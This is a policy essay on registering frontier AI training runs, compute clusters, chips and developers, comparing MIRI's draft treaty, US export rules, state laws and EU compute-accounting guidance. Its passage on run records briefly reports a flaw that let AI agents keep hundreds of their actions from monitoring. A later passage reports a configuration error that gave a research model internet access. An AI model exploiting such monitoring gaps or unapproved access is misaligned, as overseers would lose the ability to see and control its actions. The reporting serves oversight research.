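On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal procedure, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed argument about an activity's risks, backed by evidence. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

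OpenAI's proposed guidelines would have several senior managers review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that they leave out both internal and external use of the finished model. thezvi was unsure the plan would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would greatly improve on current practice.

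OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Under both the safety cases and MIRI's draft, a run needs approval before it proceeds, from OpenAI's own managers in the first case and from inspectors from two governments in the second. A registry could connect the two approaches with little extra work by requiring developers to file the safety case with the entry for the run, so that officials could read it even if they had no power to reject it.

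### Records of a finished run

The main objection to registering training runs is that a run cannot be inspected after it ends. The developer puts the chips to other work, and an inspector who visits a month later will find the same machines whether they were used to train a frontier model or to answer customers' questions. The weights remain, but an inspector cannot tell from them alone how much compute went into training. A developer could hand over the real model after declaring only half the compute used to train it.

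Supporters of registering runs reply that developers can keep records. Training software can log which chips worked on a job, for how long, and how the model's performance changed. Developers also save checkpoints during a run so that they can resume after a hardware failure. Storage is a small problem at this scale. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, so a hundred checkpoints would need about 200 terabytes, or several times that with the data needed to resume training from each one. A registry rule could require developers to keep a set of these files for several years so that inspectors could check whether the logs and checkpoints are consistent.

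The developer still writes the records, and may have a reason to falsify them. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping the transcripts of AI agents in write-once storage, so that nobody can edit them afterwards. This doesn't guarantee that the system recorded everything in the first place. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI safety measures, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

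Retained checkpoints also create a security risk, since each one is another copy of the weights that someone could steal. MIRI's draft would let inspectors review data at the training site but forbid them from removing storage devices. A national registry could likewise leave the files with the developer and record only which files exist, where they are and how long the developer must keep them.

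## The case for registering compute clusters

A compute cluster remains after a training run ends, so an inspector who missed the run can still visit the building, count the chips, and return a year later to count them again. The building is also hard to overlook. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need around 70 megawatts, plus power for cooling and other equipment. The operator has to find a site with that much electricity, order the chips, and wait for delivery.

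The UN Scientific Advisory Board gave five technical reasons for basing oversight on computing power. Frontier AI needs huge amounts of it. The hardware takes up physical space, so it is easier to detect than data or algorithms. Owners can keep other people from using a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can use it. Officials can measure computing power in operations per second, memory and connections between machines. Only a few companies make the chips or own enough of them for frontier AI. The board added that chips are politically contested because they can be withheld, and some countries already restrict their export.

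Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, compared the supply of AI chips with that of goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restrict nuclear exports (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. State-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule for them would not affect almost all of the electronics industry.

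Belfield agrees with some critics of nuclear-style inspections for AI that a trained model is intangible software, but he argues that the process of making one is tangible. He wrote that if past trends continued, the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. It would need the computing capacity of tens of millions of H100 chips and five gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people.

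The argument is much weaker for small clusters. Scher and colleagues judge that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, because their size and power use reveal them and many appear in public reports. They think intelligence services could probably also find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The case for registering clusters also depends on frontier training continuing to need huge clusters. Belfield concedes that better algorithms, a shortage of power at single sites or advances in distributed training would weaken his case. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the largest runs still need very large amounts of hardware.

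### Data-centre reports and a chip registry

Belfield's proposal starts with national rules. When he wrote in September 2024, American companies had to tell their government about large data centres, frontier training runs and large computing jobs for foreign customers. He wanted auditors of the largest data centres to receive continuing, anonymised reports on how the chips were used. In one method, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't return a solution in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips and that the site matched its reports.

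Under this scheme, cloud companies would do some of the government's work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this a normal arrangement, since airlines already check passenger lists and banks verify customers' identities.

An International AI Agency would then make the national rules consistent and monitor whether companies followed them. Belfield modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed instead that an international body certify whole countries. Belfield's agency would monitor individual firms and facilities, so it would need a list of the facilities.

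He expected inspections to come late. The IAEA was founded in 1957 but approved its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. To avoid a similar fight, AI inspectors might examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, and only at the largest clusters.

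The agency would get its leverage from a second treaty, which Belfield calls a Secure Chips Agreement. The treaty's members would export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that met the agency's standards. A state could not easily avoid these standards by stockpiling chips, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive.

To enforce the treaty, its members would need to know where the chips were, so Belfield proposed a chip registry. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer until the chip was destroyed. He thought reports from six companies would be enough to start: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would be responsible. Random audits would probably catch any serious diversion, because a frontier training run needs so many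 chips.

A chip registry would also help officials check a cluster registry. Suppose a manufacturer reports selling 50,000 chips to an operator whose registered clusters contain 35,000. The operator would have to explain where the other 15,000 are. Neither list alone would reveal the gap, since sales records don't show which chips work together and cluster entries include only what the operator declares.

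Belfield thought that an agency made up of American allies, without China, was the more likely outcome. Its registry could track chips from the six companies, but not those that Chinese companies designed and made for themselves. He also acknowledged that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent losing access to chips. That objection would apply to the export ban, which is a form of licensing, and governments could keep a chip registry without banning exports.

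### MIRI's definition of a cluster

MIRI's draft treaty would require governments to register much smaller clusters. Under its original definition of a *covered chip cluster*, a set of chips had to meet a capacity condition and be connected in at least one of three ways. MIRI amended the definition in 2026. The original also appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI.

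The set had to have more than 16 H100-equivalents. To compare different chips, the draft uses Total Processing Performance (TPP), which American export rules also use. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16 = 15,840, and 16 H100s have a total TPP of 253,440. A chip that doubles its speed by switching to 8-bit numbers keeps the same TPP, so the choice of number format doesn't affect whether a cluster exceeds the threshold.

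The chips then counted as one cluster if any of these statements was true:

- they were physically in the same place;
- the total bandwidth between separate machines was above 25 gigabits per second;
- someone had networked them to work on a job together.

The first condition would prevent an operator from avoiding registration by leaving the racks in one building unconnected until inspectors had left. The bandwidth figure is higher than internet connections outside data centres normally provide, so a group of home users would not count as a cluster. The last condition would cover distributed training over slower links.

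Three servers with eight H100s each, all in one building, would have been a covered cluster, but two would not, because they contain exactly 16 chips. A single GB200 NVL72, a server with 72 of NVIDIA's newer chips, would have counted, as would every supercomputer.

Under the draft, each government has 120 days to submit a register of its clusters to the treaty's technical body, and must update it at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues propose that it list the location, type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned, but a company with a smaller cluster might have to move it into a bigger facility and use it remotely. The drafters point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties supplied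 inventories of their large warships, and to the START I treaty of 1991, whose parties exchanged the coordinates of their strategic arms.

The draft also requires anyone moving AI chips to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval first. This requirement is a form of licensing, and the inventory could exist without it.

### Thresholds from 16 chips to 101,000

In 2024 BIS, the US Commerce Department's export bureau, proposed a reporting rule with a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s. That is some 6,300 times MIRI's threshold. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on renting out advanced chips, with a threshold between those two. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) gives it as 12,000,000 TPP, which equals about 758 H100s.

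| Source of the threshold | Size in H100s | Time to 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation | Time to 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | More than 16 | About 5 years | About 500 years |
| US export rule of November 2026 | More than about 758 | About 39 days | About 11 years |
| US reporting rule proposed in 2024 | More than about 101,000 | About 7 hours | About 29 days |

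MIRI set a low threshold of 16 H100s because its treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and a ban works only if nobody can break it on undeclared machines. With 16 H100s, a developer would need about five years to reach that limit. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which H100s process twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. They call even that "somewhat impractical". The threshold gives less protection against post-training of existing models, which the treaty would ban above 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen H100s could reach that limit in about six months, or in 73 days on their assumptions.

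The 2024 threshold would have identified the few sites that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP within about a month. Developers could have trained more slowly on smaller clusters, but they would still have had to report the run.

The export rule has a different purpose, which is to stop companies in China and other restricted countries from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. Its threshold therefore applies to how much computing power such a company receives, regardless of the data centre's size. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. The operator can't avoid the rule by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres that share computing resources or workloads count together, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

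### Lists of data centres that already exist

Researchers and governments already compile lists of data centres, though mostly for purposes other than overseeing AI training. For *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) assembled a dataset of 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, covering 123 countries and worth $360 billion in total. In 2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries. Where it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They then reviewed all the data by hand.

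American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total value. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects, which made up 5% of the value, although public information about China is scarce. Richardson and colleagues combined the 48% figure with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the capacity elsewhere, the American government might claim legal authority over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%, of the world's capacity.

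That figure is rough because it uses investment as a measure of computing capacity, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. A legal claim also doesn't guarantee control, because the host country can make one too. Still, the finding matters for a registry because a government could learn about many sites abroad by requiring its own companies to register the clusters they operate there.

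The dataset also shows how little outsiders can learn without a legal duty to report. For most projects, the number of chips was not public. About 12% had setbacks such as delays or cancellations, so a list based on announcements can include clusters that were never built.

The European Union's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres whose installed computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts to report figures such as energy and water use each year. A few hundred H100s and their servers would reach that threshold. Because the directive aims to save energy, it covers ordinary web hosting as well as AI, and the reports don't list AI chips.

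The United States created a scheme in 2024 that could have produced a public list of AI data centres abroad. From 2 October, approved foreign sites could receive American chips without a separate licence for each export (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Four government departments would vet each applicant. BIS would then publish the site's name and location in its export regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*, and the operator might have to accept inspections and new reporting duties. The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

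The new rule contains a narrower reporting duty. BIS's official announcement of 15 November (2026) describes the controls on remote access but mentions no register or reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand. Shipments to qualifying recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter or other party transferring the chips reports them. Katten describes the reports as monthly but says the recipients must file them. Whoever files the reports, BIS would receive information about chips going to American-owned sites in five countries, but not a list of the world's clusters.

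BIS also expects exporters to keep records of how foreign data centres check their customers, which is different from requiring them to file those records with a registrar. Some individual licences go further. The administration announced "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for licences covering certain Middle Eastern countries, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

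Malaysia is considering a law that would come closer to a national register of clusters. Its trade minister discussed the plan on 12 November, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, and the government expects to bring a bill to parliament in 2027. But The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that operators would have to declare only GPUs under American export controls. An operator could build a large cluster from other chips without declaring them.

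Malaysian officials could use electricity consumption as only a rough check on the declared chips, because a chip's power use varies with its workload. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* warned that this variation and a lack of physical audits could undermine the law. A site that reports low consumption might have fewer chips than it declared, or its chips might be idle.

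### What a cluster entry leaves out

Malaysian officials may also struggle to find out who is using the chips. An analyst told The Straits Times that many operators have confidentiality agreements with their customers. Colocation companies, which rent space and power to the owners of the machines, may not know who the final users are.

Even a complete entry for a cluster describes only the machines' capabilities, not their current use. The same 100,000 chips might be training a frontier model, answering chatbot users or running scientific simulations. An official could not tell from the hardware alone which company was about to train a more capable model.

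However, the entry does show the most computation a cluster could perform in a given time. At full 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s need at least 117 days to perform 10^26 operations, whatever utilisation the developer claims. With 8-bit numbers, they need at least 58 days. Officials could therefore rule out most clusters as the site of a very large, fast run and question only the operators of the few that remain. A developer could exceed one cluster's limit by combining several, so an entry should also record links to other sites. For the largest clusters, governments could add usage reports of the kind Belfield proposed.

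A cluster registry also needs addresses, which McKernon and colleagues left out of their model registry because saboteurs could use them. Listing the addresses of the largest sites adds little danger, since many of their locations are already public. A leak would add more danger for smaller and more secret sites, which is another reason not to set the registration threshold too low.

With a threshold of 16 chips, many registrants would be harmless. A university department with three H100 servers would have to register them and might have to move them to another building. Scher and colleagues reply that very few individuals own so many chips. This is a good answer for hobbyists but does little for universities, hospitals and small companies. Scher and colleagues also suggest a gradual start, in which governments would register clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those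 above 10,000 in the following thirty days. They admit that states could use the delay to hide chips and build secret data centres.

Better algorithms would increase the burden. At the rate of improvement the drafters cite, a model that needs 16 chips today would need fewer than two in two years. The threshold would have to fall as chip requirements fell to give the same protection, and the drafters accept that consumer computers would eventually matter too.

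A registry that only collects information can avoid most of this problem, because it doesn't require proof that nobody is training in secret. It could begin with clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster of that size can pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month, and intelligence services could probably find one that its owner failed to register.

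## The case for registering developers instead

A developer may train and replace several models in a year, and if it rents its chips, it may never file with a registry of clusters. The company changes more slowly. It has a legal name, managers who can answer questions, and money to pay fines. *Entity-based regulation* applies to companies with certain characteristics and covers all their risky activities.

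In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that a law on frontier AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Ball later joined the White House's science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They did not propose a registry, but a regulator enforcing such a law would need a list of the companies it covered.

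Supporters of registering developers argue first that triggers based on a model's characteristics go out of date. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers and does better on many tasks when given more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 1047. A law that applied to OpenAI as a company would have covered both versions.

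Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that lawmakers can use dangerous capabilities as the trigger. Researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities, since a company that found one in its model would bring itself under the law.

### Risks outside the model

Some risks do not come from any single model. A company might protect a valuable algorithm so poorly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe a developer with two models, a weak one that contains knowledge about biological weapons and a capable autonomous agent that does not. The two could be dangerous together, but a model registry would list them separately and might show nothing alarming about either.

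In September 2026, a configuration error gave an OpenAI research model internet access. This was also a fault in the company's systems, and an official who had read only the model's register entry could not have known about it.

American regulators already supervise whole firms in finance and insurance, where products change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is closer to banking than to drug making, because a developer keeps changing its systems after release and has to keep defending them against new attacks. A medicine rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve each drug separately. A bank's mistake, however, can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

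The comparison with banking supports supervising developers continuously, but bank supervisors have tools that AI regulators lack. For example, they can check a bank's capital against its loans, while there is no agreed equivalent for an AI company's safety.

Registering developers also avoids some arguments about what counts as a new model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests regulating developers or model families, because two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning and separate requirements for each could be redundant. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that developers report at regular intervals on major new capabilities in anything they are training, storing or deploying. Between reports, developers would disclose any decision likely to add substantial capability or risk. These duties would not depend on what counts as a new model, though developers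 would still have to judge which capabilities were "major".

### A trigger based on spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a law that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration, and lawmakers could change it or count only spending on computing power.

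They prefer a spending threshold because spending changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators without technical training can understand it. A high threshold also spares start-ups and lets a regulator with few experts concentrate on the leading companies. They estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers, few enough for a small office to supervise.

Ball later wrote a complete bill with a different version of the trigger. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require any developer that had spent at least $1 billion over the preceding 36 months to publish a safety framework. That averages about $333 million a year, so the bill would reach smaller developers than the sample wording. However, it leaves out planned spending and gives a newly covered developer 120 days to publish after its audited accounts first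 show that it has passed the threshold.

Suppose a new company spends $100 million a month from January 2027. The sample wording would cover it from the start of the year, because it plans to spend $1.2 billion. Under the later bill, it would cross the $1 billion threshold at the end of October. If its audited accounts appeared at the end of March 2028, it would have until late July to publish its framework, about nine months after crossing the threshold. A registry that copied this timetable might not list the company until after it had trained and released a model.

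A company might try to avoid either trigger by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this trick in banking, labour and bankruptcy law, and that so few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. Ball's bill adds together the spending of companies under common control and treats ownership of 25% of the voting interests as control.

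Honest companies could still disagree about the total. A search company that also develops AI would have to decide which engineers' salaries and which data centres count as frontier research. Revenue is easier to check because it already appears as a total in a company's accounts.

### California, New York and Illinois

ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counted three states with laws on frontier safety frameworks by August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect first, on 1 January 2026. It defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*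 (2026).

All frontier developers in California must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, usually every three months. Registration is not among the six main duties that National Law Review lists.

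When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it covered companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for such training, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced this spending test with California's revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the change narrowed the group of companies with the heaviest duties and could make it easier to comply in both states.

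The earlier version also covered distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A distilled model could count as a frontier model if its computing costs exceeded $5 million. The final definition has no such clause, so a company that only distils other companies' models could stay below 10^26 operations and be left off the list.

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers. The audits address a weakness of relying on companies' own reports, because an outsider checks whether each company has done what it claims.

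California and New York have moved only part of the way towards Ball and Ramakrishnan's position. Their laws put duties on companies, but only on those that have trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 operations, so officials still have to decide how to count training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a mixed trigger of this kind and call it a sensible intermediate step.

### What New York requires

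New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reported. Large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. A new office called DIGIT runs the scheme within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

The official text of the law, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires a disclosure statement with:

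- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its main place of business and each office in New York;
- its major owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a public one, and for private companies also former 5% owners from the past five years;
- the names and details of three contacts, the first of whom must handle official enquiries.

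The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the frontier model gets a new owner. Registered developers share the cost of running the scheme. DIGIT must publish a list of them, without their contact details.

The law forbids a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current statement. DIGIT has no power to refuse a complete and truthful statement, so this is a registry rather than a licence. A large company has to register by the time it begins its first training run above the threshold, but it need not file a new statement for each later run.

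After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue. The state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document and $3 million for each later one. The Paypers reported that a spokesperson would not explain how the state would pursue companies that fail to register.

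The statement does not have to list any models, training runs or clusters. Officials learn more from the other documents that large developers must provide. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, these include a public safety framework and confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, each due within 30 days of the quarter's end. The summaries can reveal problems with unreleased models, which a registry of released models would miss.

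DIGIT could also make the registry more informative by adding questions about models or data centres. The law seems to allow this, because it requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office".

### Developers that a revenue test misses

Government laboratories may have no revenue. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes them in any case, because it defines a developer as a nongovernmental person or organisation. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the work of Empire AI, a research computing consortium. An international registry that also excluded government laboratories would leave out military projects. A spending trigger could include them if governments agreed to report their budgets, though many would want to keep military research secret.

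New companies can also train powerful models before they sell anything. A 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP on 32,500 H100s uses about 70 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost roughly $140 million, which a start-up could raise from investors.

Suppose a start-up with no sales spends $1.2 billion in its first year, including $140 million on one such run.

| Trigger | Does it cover the start-up? |
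|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: $1 billion in a year, spent or planned | Yes, from the start of the year |
| Ball's bill: $1 billion over 36 months | Yes, once it has spent $1 billion |
| New York's original test: a trained frontier model and $100 million on training compute | Yes, once the run is finished |
| California and New York now: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Only as an ordinary frontier developer |

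In New York the start-up would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about its model on release, but it would not have to register. If it earned its first $500 million the following year, it would not become a large developer until the year after that. A start-up that spent only $300 million in total would also avoid both billion-dollar triggers, at least at first.

The simplest correction would be to make every frontier developer register, but impose the heavier duties only on the large ones. Filling in a form with names, addresses and owners is little work for a small company, so there is less reason to exempt it from registration than from writing a safety framework.

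Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, supervising the leading companies would still be necessary but not enough, and that they have no very good answer for the rest.

### A company's records

An inspector who goes to the address in a New York entry arrives at an office. The chips may be in another state, in a cloud company's building whose address the entry does not list. The entry also does not describe a computation that the inspector could check against the hardware.

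The best argument for registering developers is that they have the records. A developer knows which models it has trained, which runs it plans, where it rents chips and who approved each decision. Officials who start with a cluster or a finished model would need to find the responsible company before they could ask for this information. Ball's bill would require a developer's safety framework to state which models and training runs it covers, describe how the company authorises runs, and name the responsible managers.

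A registrar could build on such records by requiring each developer to list its models, runs and clusters in its entry, much as American drug makers list their products under their registered establishments. Officials would then know which places and computations to inspect, and could hold one company responsible if the list was wrong.

But the developer would write that list itself, and could leave out a secret project. If it rents chips, officials can check the list against the cloud company's bills and usage logs. If it owns the data centre, it also keeps the usage records, so officials would need evidence from the hardware or from chip suppliers to find what is missing.

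## Which unit can be defined clearly

An honest developer or data centre operator has to know how many entries to file. Clusters are the easiest to count, because the operator can count chips and cables, as long as the rule fixes a number format and a connection speed. For a training run, the developer needs a list of which computations to include. Models are the hardest to count, because developers keep changing them and nothing in the weights marks where one model ends and another begins. A registry of companies avoids most of these questions, but its rules have to define what counts as spending or revenue.

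### When an altered model becomes a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed official account of what counts as one model. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the AI Act, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. Under them, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the same company later does to the model, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model, before and after release. A developer that updates its chatbot every month therefore has one model and must keep one set of documents up to date.

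A company that alters another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the alteration used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the systemic-risk class, the new provider must also notify the Commission.

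The 90-day run on 10,000 H100s used about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so another company that trained the finished model further on the same cluster would reach a third of that after 30 days and have a new model. The original developer could train it for another 30 or 60 days and still have the same model. The Commission treats the two differently because a developer must keep assessing the risks of its own model but can't reasonably foresee what another company's large modification will do. This is a good way to decide who is responsible for a model, but it makes the number of models depend on who did the training.

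Outsiders often don't know how much compute the original model took. If they can't estimate it either, the guidelines instead use a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other model. In the example, the other company would then become a provider after about ten days instead of 30.

The European Commission chose a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute, so a fixed amount of compute would treat similar changes to large and small models differently. Few modifications currently reach a third. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers by modifying a model only in exceptional circumstances.

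The fraction is easy to apply, but some alterations that use little compute matter a great deal. According to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, developers began using new techniques for reasoning models around September 2024. With these techniques, $2 million of post-training on a model that cost $20 million to pre-train could match a model that cost $200 million to pre-train. Epoch AI calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate. If an outside company had done that post-training, it would have used about a tenth of the original compute, which is too little to require a new entry.

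Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, often with little new training, causes other problems. Under the guidelines, a merged model's total includes the compute used to produce the weights it combines, so merging two models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each would produce one of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. But if both came from the same pre-trained model, the developer would have to decide whether to count the shared training twice, because the guidelines have no rule for this. It is also unclear whether a company that merges two published models has "used" their training compute under the one-third test.

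When a developer distils a stronger model (the teacher) into a new one (the student), the guidelines do not count the teacher's training towards the student's total. They also list distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to define, but do not specify whether the student counts as the same model as its teacher when one company trains both.

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, conclude that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. They propose two ways to measure how much its behaviour has changed. One rates the original and the altered model on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the differences. If the ratings go from 3, 4, 2 and 3 to 3, 5, 2 and 4, the distance is 0 + 1 + 0 + 1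 = 2. The other compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions:

**similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)**

Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If the observed agreement is 0.8 and the expected agreement is 0.5, the similarity is 0.6. A score of 1 means perfect agreement.

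Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the ability ratings for general-purpose models because they capture broad changes. But the ratings could miss a model that had improved at only a few tasks, and those might be the most important ones for a registry to track, such as designing pathogens. Comparing answers works better for a single field, although the result depends heavily on the choice of questions. The researchers consider setting a threshold a policy decision and leave it open, so a developer could not yet use either method to decide whether to file.

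Some changes clearly need no new entry, such as storing the weights in a different file format. Better prompts and tools can improve a model's results without altering the model. A new purpose can still matter for other duties. CERRE, a Brussels think tank, points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that repurposing an AI system can move it into a stricter class under the Act. Models that keep learning from their users are much harder to list because no version is final. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how far such a model could change.

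### What counts towards a training run

A developer may interrupt a run, repeat part of it, and train the same weights again months later. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, that what counts as a separate training run becomes less clear as developers train continuously and in several stages. They would count all compute that directly changes the deployed model's weights, with specific exceptions. The Commission's general rule is broader and covers all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

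| Computation | Does it count towards the EU's cumulative total? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No |
| Training separate reward models, which score the main model's outputs | No |
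| Safety tests and other evaluations that do not improve the model | No |
| Exploratory experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Synthetic data, which another model generates for use in training, can dominate the total. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. Suppose a teacher with a trillion parameters writes ten trillion tokens, and the developer keeps one trillion of them to train a student with 100 billion parameters. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and training on one takes roughly six:

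- generating the data: 2 × 10^12 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP
- training the student: 6 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

The total is about twice the European threshold, and 97% of it comes from making the data. If the same data were already public, the developer would count only the student's training and stay far below the threshold. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data for a practical reason: developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public data. But the exclusion means that two identical student models could have totals that differ by a factor of 34.

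Reinforcement learning raises a similar question, because the model makes many attempts at each task during training. The Commission's general rule would include the compute used for these attempts, since they contribute to the model's capabilities. These attempts matter more than they used to. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

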